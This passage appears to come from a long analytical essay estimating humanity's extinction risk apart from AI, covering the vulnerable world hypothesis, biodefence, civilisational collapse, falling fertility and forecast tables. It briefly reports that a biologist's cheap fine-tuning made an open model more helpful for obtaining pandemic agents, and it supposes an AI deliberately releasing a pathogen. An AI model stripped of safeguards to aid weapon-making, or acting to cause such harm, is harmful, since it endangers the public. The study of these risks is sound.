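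Bostrom discusses four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, narrowing the range of human motives, policing people much more effectively before they act, and establishing effective global governance. He expects little from restricting technology in general or from changing motives. He concludes that a general ability to protect civilisation would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance, including real-time surveillance of everyone on Earth. He treats this as one consideration to weigh against others. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

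Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis could be true without humanity going extinct. He counts as devastation either the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He mentions a stronger version in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. Only that version would directly contradict the claim that humanity is default-alive in the indefinite sense.

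### Whether the world is vulnerable

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if it remains in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen believed this for most of his life but now takes the Vulnerable World Hypothesis seriously, and he sees a range of positions between the two.

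Humanity's record of surviving its inventions gives only weak support to the friendly view. Nielsen argues that an easy way to destroy the world could exist even though chance hasn't produced one, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas scientists can use their understanding to search for dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would think one impossible. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could easily start a fire that spread across the planet.

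Nielsen also points out that the danger of an invention depends partly on the state of the world. Whether a virus causes a pandemic, for example, depends on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. A potential black ball might therefore turn out grey if people prepared defences before anyone drew it.

Supporters of open scientific progress use this point to argue for faster invention. Cheap vaccines or better masks could protect people from bioterrorism without mass surveillance. If every dangerous invention has such an antidote, they argue, more people inventing in parallel will make the antidote more likely to arrive in time. A simplified urn with 100 balls, one black and one its antidote, illustrates the benefit. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote has a 50% chance of coming first. If they draw ten at a time, both balls have a 1-in-11 chance of coming out together,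 and the chance of having the antidote in time rises to about 55%.

That modest gain depends on an antidote working as soon as someone discovers it, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Faster research could shorten the period between a weapon and its antidote, but it would not by itself speed up manufacturing or persuade people to accept a vaccine.

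Bostrom instead favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Critics object that nobody can foresee the distant consequences of basic research, and that the most dangerous users are the least likely to obey restrictions. These are good reasons to avoid broad bans, but they have less force in clear cases such as mirror bacteria. Nielsen worries that markets provide too little safety because its benefits go to everyone, and he suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others.

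The apocalyptic residual is real, since some people do want to end the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them scientifically trained. Its leaders at first only predicted an apocalypse, but after failing to win political power in 1990 they tried to cause one. Nielsen cites a historian's account that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. Aum's case shows that money, expertise and intent may not be enough to cause mass destruction with the methods available at the time.

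The most controversial part of Bostrom's argument is his remedy, a world state with total surveillance. Such a state could itself become a catastrophe, since governments have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history. It might suppress useful inventions to protect its rulers, or develop dangerous weapons to stay in power. If it went wrong, no rival state would exist to limit the damage. Existing governments also often fail to solve problems well within their power, such as wasteful farm subsidies.

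Defenders of Bostrom reply that he is analysing what a particular kind of invention would require, and that countries can regulate one technology together without forming a world government. Strong powers might be needed only temporarily, though governments rarely give them up willingly. The objections to a surveillance state are convincing, but they don't make a black ball any less likely. If the hypothesis is true and the remedy is too dangerous, humanity has one less way to protect itself.

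### Defences against pathogens

Governments can reduce the danger from pathogens without watching everyone, for example by making dangerous materials harder to get. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check each customer and compare each order with known threats. Bostrom goes further, proposing that a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that people could not buy their own machines. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for federally funded institutions to use only suppliers that screen orders and customers. Most countries still left screening to the companies' discretion that year.

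Early warning would give people more time to isolate. Wastewater monitoring can detect an infection before patients reach hospital, because people may shed a pathogen before they feel ill. Most programmes look for known diseases, so they could miss a new one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could catch unfamiliar pathogens too, but it costs more. After a series of crisis exercises, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues proposed in *Infinite Potential* (2026) that the US government strengthen its biological surveillance and early warning.

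Companies developed the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, much faster than any earlier vaccine, but millions of people died before most of the world could get a dose. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Scientists can adapt this kind of vaccine to a new virus faster than any other. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps could help from the first day of an outbreak, because they remove or inactivate airborne pathogens even if nobody has identified them. American engineers published a standard for these systems in 2023, but building owners generally don't have to follow it.

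Better defences might also discourage attacks. A RAND report from August 2026 proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological weapons and treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Preparedness is more likely to deter a state or a group with political aims than someone determined to cause an apocalypse. But preventing extinction requires much less than preventing a pandemic, because it would be enough for some communities to stay uninfected and able to feed themselves.

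### How existing AI changes the risk

AI could help future attackers overcome the lack of expertise that hindered past ones. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic added stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took comparable precautions with ChatGPT agent that July, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Models have become much more capable since then. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

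A company's safeguards are also much weaker once people can download a model and modify it. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars of additional training to make one openly available model far more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have done considerable work to evaluate such risks, but that practical steps to reduce them remain underdeveloped. The US policy on dangerous research generally allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will monitor the field instead.

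AI can also strengthen defences by helping scientists design vaccines and drugs and recognise unusual outbreaks sooner. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes both AI's potential to advance medicine and the growing risk that people will misuse it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. In the short term the danger may grow faster, because one capable attacker could use a model immediately, while a new vaccine or monitoring system needs trials, factories and public money. Over several decades the balance could shift towards defence if governments fund it.

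Stopping AI at today's level would not restore the world of 2019, when Bostrom published his hypothesis. Nobody could recall every copy of the models people have already downloaded, and users would keep finding new uses for them. Biotechnology would also keep improving. But a halt would prevent more powerful systems from further reducing the expertise an attacker needs, and from discovering dangerous technologies that Nielsen thinks might otherwise take humans centuries to find.

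## Collapse, recovery and slow decline

All the disasters described so far are much more likely to leave survivors than to kill everyone. Humanity could lose most of its people and all its industry and still be default-alive in the this-century sense. Whether it was default-alive in the indefinite sense would also depend on whether the survivors eventually rebuilt. If they never could, the collapse would be an existential catastrophe rather than a terrible setback. A long decline in births might have the same result without any disaster.

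### What survivors would need

To recover, humanity would first need enough survivors to avoid severe inbreeding. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied collapse with funding from the Forethought Foundation, puts this minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) gives her estimate that as few as 300 survivors could restore humanity's numbers. A smaller group would suffer more inherited disease but would not necessarily die out. Rodriguez notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Even a population below the forecasters' extinction threshold of 5,000 could therefore in principle repopulate the Earth.

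Survivors would also need food. Rodriguez cites estimates that the planet could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers, or as many as 3 billion people with advanced subsistence farming. People can live without industry and most scientific knowledge, as nearly everyone did until about 1800. But a civilisation that never regained them could not deflect an asteroid or develop a vaccine.

### Why collapse would rarely end in extinction

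Rodriguez defines collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, such as power, transport, industrial farming and government, failing for more than six months. She asks whether each of three catastrophes would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| People killed at first | Initial survivors | Other damage | People who survive the aftermath | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
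| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, cooling, biological weapons | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects most of the initial survivors to die, because the food and goods left in shops and warehouses would support billions of people for only a few months to a year. People would fight over these supplies until few enough remained for the supplies to last. Those people would then have what she calls a grace period, perhaps a year to a decade, to learn to farm, fish or hunt. After the worst catastrophe, so few people would survive that supplies would spoil before they ran out.

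Many people already know how to grow their own food. Rodriguez estimates that 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land and tools they need in the mildest case. The record of stranded explorers is less encouraging. The Franklin expedition's more than 100 well-equipped men, for example, died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez found almost all the knowledge that such expeditions had lacked in a popular survival handbook, but hungry survivors would find those skills harder to use than to read about.

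Rodriguez's main argument is that scattered groups of survivors would be unlikely to all die out. Suppose that 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance would be 45%, but she finds it implausible that a group of that size would be so likely to die out.

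The assumption that groups survive or die independently matters more than the number of groups. If a single cause, such as a pathogen that persisted in wild animals, had a 2% chance of killing every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 2% however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that links between groups' fates would raise the risk, but she expects distance and the loss of transport to keep most of their fates separate, unless only one small region remained habitable. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

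These are informed guesses. Rodriguez spent between one and ten hours on most of the questions and calls her estimates of leftover supplies very rough. The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in the chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but he advised on her wider project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The strongest evidence is that people with stone tools lived for many thousands of years in almost every climate on Earth.

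### Whether survivors could rebuild industry

Rodriguez's estimates cover only the first generation and leave out the possibility that survivors never rebuild. Farming should return, because people invented it independently in several parts of the world and survivors would start with crops that farmers have improved over thousands of years. Industry is less certain to return, since the industrial revolution began only once. That does not show its start was a fluke, because industry spread from Britain before any other society had much time to industrialise independently.

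MacAskill worries that survivors would lack easily reached coal. Early industrial Britain had coal near the surface, and one of the first uses of steam engines was to pump water out of coal mines. People have since dug up much of the most accessible coal, although large open-pit mines in places like Wyoming still hold a great deal.

Survivors could partly replace coal with charcoal, which Brazilian ironworks still use. An acre of managed woodland yields about as much heat each year as a tonne of coal, by the historian E. A. Wrigley's rule of thumb. Britain burned roughly 15 million tonnes of coal a year around 1800, so replacing it would have taken about a quarter of the country's land. That would have been very difficult on a crowded island that needed its fields for food. A few million people on a nearly empty continent would have far more woodland each, and rivers for water power. A shortage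 of coal might make industry return more slowly and on a smaller scale, but it probably would not prevent it.

Metals would be easier to find at first. Miners have used up many of the richest shallow ores, and typical copper ore is now less than 1% copper, but the copper wiring in an abandoned city is almost pure. Survivors could also reuse steel from buildings and vehicles, though much of it would rust within a few centuries.

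Skills could disappear sooner than materials. No one person knows how to make a computer chip, and most digital records would become unreadable within decades. But survivors would not need chips to rebuild the technology of 1900. They would also have two advantages over the people who first developed it: many printed books, and the knowledge that electricity, vaccines and engines are possible. Rodriguez also recommends preserving knowledge and resources for them.

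Recovery could take centuries or millennia, and another disaster might strike during that time. If 800,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, they would reach 1 billion, roughly the world's population in 1800, after about 710 years. At 0.1% a year, closer to the rates before industrialisation, it would take about 7,100 years.

Natural extinction during that period seems fairly unlikely, because humans survived most of the past 200,000 years while few, scattered and without metal tools. The upper bound of 1 in 87,000 a year should therefore roughly apply to survivors too. It implies at most an 11% chance of natural extinction during a 10,000-year recovery, and the rates for other mammals suggest 2% or less. But survivors might also face threats that earlier humans did not, such as a warmer climate or an engineered disease.

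A civilisation that recovered could build nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens again. It might collapse repeatedly, and each time the next civilisation would inherit less accessible fuel and ore. If every collapse carried a 10% chance that nobody ever rebuilt, the chance of recovering from seven in a row would be 48%. Humanity could therefore be likely to recover from any one collapse and still not be default-alive in the indefinite sense.

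### What past collapses show

Historians usually mean something milder by collapse. In *Theories and Models*, Roman quotes the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition, a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. By that standard, many societies have collapsed while most of their people went on farming. The collection *How Worlds Collapse* includes case studies of such societies and a chapter by Haydn Belfield, "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", on how this history bears on humanity's survival.

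In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who also led the *Climate Endgame* paper, studies 324 cases of regimes and empires that collapsed. He calls large societies built on domination "Goliaths" and argues that they tend to fail because elites capture their resources and inequality weakens them. According to Publishers Weekly, he contrasts them with bands of hunter-gatherers, which could split up and rejoin as conditions changed.

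Kemp also argues that collapse was often good for ordinary people. After the fall of Rome, people grew taller and healthier than under the empire, according to a summary from the bookseller Past Forward. He thinks historians have missed this because most surviving evidence comes from the rich. Height is a useful measure because it reflects childhood diet and disease, but it leaves out those who died before growing up and doesn't show how many people died as the empire broke apart.

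Kemp expects a modern collapse to be more severe, and his publisher describes it as likely to be global, swift and irreversible. When Rome fell, most people already grew food, whereas billions now depend on distant farms, fuel and fertiliser. Some states now also have nuclear weapons. Past societies that collapsed had neighbours who kept their skills and could trade with them, but a worldwide collapse would leave no such neighbours.

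These are good reasons to expect more deaths and a slower recovery, but they do not show that recovery would be impossible. Kemp's view that the modern world is fragile is compatible with Rodriguez's view that survivors would be resilient. Trade and finance could spread a breakdown to every country, but once they had stopped, a failure in one remaining community would no longer spread to the others.

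### Decline without disaster

Humanity could also shrink because people have too few children. The fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. Where few children die, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. Geruso and Spears (2026) point out in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that the worldwide rate has fallen from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2 today.

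The latest UN projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, give an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In the central projection, it peaks at 10.29 billion in 2084 and falls to 10.18 billion by 2100. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect the decline to start much sooner. Using more recent birth registrations, they estimate that global fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19 births per woman, just below their estimate of the current replacement level, 2.20, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. If trends continue, they expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. The gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is well within the margin of error, but fertility is falling quickly even in many poorer countries. In 2025 it was 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in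 Thailand.

These projections show no threat to humanity this century, but continued low fertility could become one later. The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso make this case in *After the Spike* (2025), whose title refers to a graph of population over many thousands of years on which the modern era looks like a narrow spike. *The Depopulation Bomb* (Ip, 2025) quotes their observation that two-thirds of people already live in countries where fertility is below two children per woman. They argue that people should want the population to level off instead of shrinking, and that governments should not use coercion to achieve this.

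At 1.6 children per woman, each generation is about 0.77 times (1.6/2.08) as large as the one before. After n generations, a population of 10 billion becomes 10 billion × 0.77ⁿ. If a generation lasts 30 years, the population shrinks as follows.

| Population | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 | 260 |
| 100 million | 18 | 530 |
| 1 million | 35 | 1,060 |
| 5,000 | 56 | 1,670 |

*With a Whimper*, an earlier paper by Geruso and Spears (2023), used a model that tracks each generation by age. If the whole world converged on the US fertility rate of 1.66 after 2100, annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to below 10 million by 2445. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. The exact rate matters little, since births would still fall below 10 million in 2660 at a rate of 1.8 and in 2270 at a rate of 1.0. Geruso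 and Spears worry that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to some other disaster, though they do not expect the decline itself to continue down to the last couple.

### Whether births will recover

Nothing obvious would make fertility settle at the replacement rate, though many people assume it will. Average fertility results from couples' separate choices about the size of their own families. The title of Weil (2024), *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, makes the same point and also disputes that replacement is the best rate.

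So far the record supports Geruso and Spears. They looked at the average number of children women had by the end of their childbearing years. In 27 countries with good records, this average fell below 1.9 for some group of women born since 1950, and it has not risen above 2 again in any of them. Annual fertility rates do sometimes recover, partly because women who postponed having children have them later. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) identifies 55 countries and territories where the annual rate had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. The rate later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but it has since dropped below 1.5 again in 32 of those 40.

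Geruso and Spears find that policies to encourage births, too, can change the number of births in a given year without much changing how many children women have in total. Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland each spend twice as large a share of income on family benefits as the United States, but none had a higher fertility rate in 2019.

But a few decades of evidence can't support a forecast for 1,000 years. Geruso and Spears cite a statistical projection that puts the chance of fertility returning to replacement by 2300 at 10%, and the chance should be larger over longer periods.

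High-fertility groups, such as the Amish, are one reason to expect an eventual recovery. Suppose that women in a world of 10 billion people average 1.6 children each, except in a group of 1 million, where they average three children who stay in the group. That group would grow by 44% each generation. The world's population would shrink for about 14 generations, or 420 years, reach a low of roughly 425 million, and then grow again.

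Geruso and Spears reply that real groups don't behave like this. High fertility used to mean six children and now often means 2.5, and many children leave the group they grew up in. A group that averaged three children would have to keep more than 69% of them to avoid shrinking. Geruso and Spears also cite a simulation in which such groups would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

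Their reply is convincing for the next few centuries but much weaker over the 1,700 years that extinction would take. To prevent extinction, only one group would have to keep its birth rate above replacement, and over dozens of generations any such group would make up a growing share of humanity.

The causes of low fertility might also weaken as the population shrank. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick tentatively blame modern life, with its long education and demanding careers, for making it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. If they are right, a population too small to sustain a modern economy would lose some of the conditions that had been shrinking it. That would be a reason to expect survival, though perhaps only after a collapse.

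### How a shrinking population could end growth

A shrinking population could stop technological progress long before it threatened survival. The economist Charles Jones explained how in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). His argument depends on people being able to share ideas without using them up. Any number of builders can use Pythagoras's theorem, for example. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, A, and people are needed to discover new ones.

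In the simplest version, a fixed share of the population does research, and ideas grow at a rate proportional to the population, N:

(dA/dt)/A = αN

Here α measures how productive research is. If the population shrinks at a constant rate η, the growth rate of ideas shrinks at the same rate. If that growth rate starts at g₀, all future growth adds up to g₀/η, so the stock of ideas can never exceed e^(g₀/η) times its present level.

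With 1.6 children per woman, the population eventually shrinks by about 0.87% a year. If the stock of ideas were growing by 1% a year when this decline began, it could increase by a factor of at most e^(1/0.87), or about 3.2, however long people kept working. The limit is lower if each discovery makes the next one harder. Multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by A^(−β) accounts for this and changes the limit to (1 + βg₀/η)^(1/β). With β = 3, the limit is about 1.6.

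In the outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet, living standards level off while the population dwindles away. He also found that if a society waits too long to respond, even the best possible policy might fail to restore population growth.

The share of people who do research could rise, since many talented people still lack the education or opportunity to do it. If the share doubled at the start of the decline, the limit would rise from 3.2 to about 10 in the simple version, but only from 1.6 to 2.0 in the version where ideas get harder to find. Such increases could delay the slowdown for generations but not prevent it, because the share cannot rise above 100%.

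AI could do some of the research instead. Today's systems help scientists make discoveries, and could raise the limit by making each researcher more productive. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep producing ideas as the number of human researchers approached zero, and a system that could do that would probably count as transformative.

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and two colleagues found that lower birth rates have raised output per worker in recent decades, according to MIT Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026). Their data include local labour markets in the United States. This is good evidence against the fear that an ageing population soon makes workers poorer, but it does not test Jones's mechanism, because a town with few births can still use ideas from elsewhere, which a shrinking world could not do.

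Jones may even have been too optimistic, because his model assumes that people never lose ideas. Geruso and Spears note that keeping knowledge usable takes work, and a smaller population would have fewer specialists to do it. Better information technology might make up for having fewer specialists, but otherwise living standards could fall.

### Two meanings of a stagnant future

Stagnation could be bad in itself or because it is dangerous. Suppose that 10 million people lived comfortably for a million years with the technology of 2100 and faced no serious threats. Humanity would survive, but it might miss a far larger and better future. Nobody in this small civilisation would have to be unhappy, so how bad that loss would be depends on whether one accepts an impersonal view, on which an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

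Stagnation would be dangerous if it left humanity exposed to threats that progress could have removed. Geruso and Spears give the example of an asteroid that will kill everyone unless people pay to deflect it. The cost is the same whatever the size of the population. If people were equally rich, a 0.1% tax on 10 billion of them would raise twice as much as a 50% tax on 10 million. The smaller population would probably also be poorer per person, and might have no rocket industry.

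But some human-made threats would decline with the population, and Geruso and Spears leave these out of their example. A population a thousandth the size would include far fewer people who could build a pathogen and wanted to use it. Progress can also create new weapons, so stopping it would remove some dangers while preserving others. However, a stagnant civilisation could not keep reducing its risk through new defences, and any yearly risk that stays above a fixed positive level eventually leads to catastrophe.

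## Forecasts of extinction this century, with AI taken out

Whether humanity would survive this century without transformative AI depends on the total risk from everything else, including threats that nobody has identified yet. Most published totals include AI, often as the largest risk. Two sources break their totals down by cause: a table in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

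### Ord's table

Ord gave his best guess of the chance that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Cause | Chance by 2120 |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
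| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

If the risks are independent, the rows give a total risk of 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. Without the AI row, the total is 8.7%, or about 1 in 11.

Simple subtraction gives a lower figure. James Fodor's *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes that Ord attributes about ten percentage points of his total to unaligned AI, which would leave 6.7%. About half of the gap between 6.7% and 8.7% is rounding. The rest arises because subtraction counts every future that AI would end as safe, even though some of those futures also contain a second catastrophe.

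Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and "other" human-made risks account for nearly all of the 8.7%. The remaining rows, including nuclear war and climate change, add up to about 0.3%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary, calls the figures for "other" and unforeseen risks surprisingly high. It says the "other" category covers lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Nobody can check a figure for unforeseen risks against a record or a model, but it should not be zero, since a careful list of threats written in 1900 would have omitted nuclear winter and engineered viruses.

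The 8.7% is also too high as an estimate of extinction risk, because Ord's existential catastrophes include dystopias and collapses from which humanity never recovers. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If all the non-AI figures were wrong by that much in the same direction, their total would be about 3% or 25%.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were lower than in the worst scenarios and scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and a major funder of work on nuclear arms control had withdrawn. He saw a mixed picture for AI and for pandemics, where COVID-19 had led to much faster vaccine development but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Ord gave no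 new numbers, because he had rounded the originals heavily and thought none had changed much. Tripling his figure for nuclear war would add only 0.2 percentage points to the total.

Other people's estimates vary much more than threefold. In Aird's (2020) database, estimates for engineered pandemics range from Fodor's 0.0002% for extinction to Ord's 1 in 30. Participants at a 2008 conference gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. They put the risk from nanotechnology weapons and from superintelligent AI at 5% each, whereas Ord's table includes nanotechnology only within "other" risks. Aird warns that many of the forecasters had probably seen one another's figures, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

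### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It had 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions and forecast again. The published medians come from the last of four stages.

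The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants also predicted the other superforecasters' and experts' forecasts, and scored higher the closer they came. The organisers also offered prizes for good written arguments. They used the usual thresholds of 10% of humanity dying for a catastrophe and 5,000 survivors for extinction.

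Participants answered the questions about pathogens in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without giving written reasons, because open discussion might have generated dangerous ideas.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered or natural pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

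The expert figures for single causes come from specialists in that cause. There were 29 specialists for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons, but only seven for pathogens, according to Bridget Williams's analysis of the biological questions. The superforecasters also gave a 0.0043% chance of extinction from natural causes other than disease.

Both groups thought catastrophe much more likely than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives a median for catastrophe from any cause of 9% among superforecasters and 20% among experts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports superforecaster and expert medians of 2.13% and 12% for AI, and 4% and 8% for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters gave pathogens 1.8%, slightly more than half of it from natural pathogens. Dividing the nuclear catastrophe medians by the nuclear extinction medians suggests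 that superforecasters expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction, and experts about one in 15.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

The organisers hoped that superforecasters and experts would persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views because they had little reason to fear being proved wrong soon. The researchers found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

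The format may also have hindered persuasion. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the discussion was spread over too many questions to resolve the main disagreements, according to his account quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Another participant recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback from others.

The groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but proportionally they disagreed most about pathogens, where the specialists' figure for extinction was 84 times the superforecasters'. Yet they gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and biological weapons attacks. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimate to the routes that would produce it, or that the specialists may have had another route in mind, such as an AI that deliberately releases a pathogen. If the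 second explanation is right, part of the specialists' 1.01% is a risk from AI.

### Why removing AI is not simple subtraction

The tournament's figures give different answers depending on how one removes AI.

| Extinction by 2100 without AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Add the medians for other causes | 0.09% | 1.6% |
| Subtract the AI median from the total | 0.62% | 3% |

The results conflict partly because the medians for separate threats don't add up to the median for total risk. Suppose three forecasters each give 3% to a different threat and 0.1% to each of the other two, for a total of about 3.2%. The median for each threat is then 0.1%, so the three medians add up to 0.3%, less than a tenth of the median total. The effect was probably weaker in the tournament, where people who gave high figures for one risk tended to give high figures for the others. The total also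 covers causes that had no extinction question of their own, such as climate change and unknown inventions.

Subtracting AI risk from total risk can also give badly wrong results. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and AI specialists put the chance of one caused by AI at 12%, which leaves 8% for all other causes. But nuclear specialists gave 8% to nuclear weapons alone, which would leave nothing for pandemics.

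Even perfectly consistent forecasts from one person would not be enough to work out the risk of extinction without AI, because removing AI changes the other risks. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely futures for a world that builds transformative AI, AI directly causes extinction in 100, something else does so in 20, and humanity survives in 880. The number of extinctions without AI depends on facts that these totals leave out.

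| Assumption | Extinctions in 1,000 futures without AI |
|---|---|
| The 100 futures spared from AI face no other danger | 20 |
| They face the same other dangers as the rest | 22 |
| They are unusually reckless, with a 10% risk from other causes | 30 |
| AI had contributed to half of the 20 other extinctions | 11 |
| AI had prevented 15 extinctions from other causes | 39 |

The last two rows assume that the futures spared from extinction by AI otherwise resemble the rest. Forecasts of 12% in total and 10% from AI are therefore compatible with a risk without AI of 1.1% to 3.9%, and more extreme assumptions would widen the range.

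Ord has described a similar effect for climate change. He puts its direct risk at 0.1%, but in an interview that Aird cites, he guessed that existential risk would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower in a century without climate change. International tension would fall, and people who now work on the climate could turn to other dangers.

It is unclear whether transformative AI would raise or lower the risks from war and disease, since more capable systems could bring both new weapons and new defences. The tournament does not resolve this, because nobody made forecasts for a world without transformative AI. Participants' figures for war and disease average over futures with and without it. Participants raised the effect of transformative AI on nuclear war as one open question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

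Deleting a row labelled "AI" also may not remove all the risk that AI would cause. Ord discusses deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of human control as well as an AI that seizes power, but it is unclear which of these his 1 in 10 estimate includes, so some AI risk may remain in his other rows.

### What the forecasters' record shows

The tournament's 59 questions often asked about several dates or measures, which gave 172 forecasts in all, and 38 of these had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow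 trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.6 million from experts.

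These results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figure for AI. They are weaker evidence about other causes of extinction, although people who underestimated AI may also have underestimated how much it would help someone make a pathogen. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks, so we can't use that accuracy to decide which group to believe about extinction. More questions will resolve in 2030.

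Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the dispute, because it would favour a forecast of 99% survival over one of 94% by a factor of only 1.05. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes so slowly.

### Reasons to distrust very small numbers

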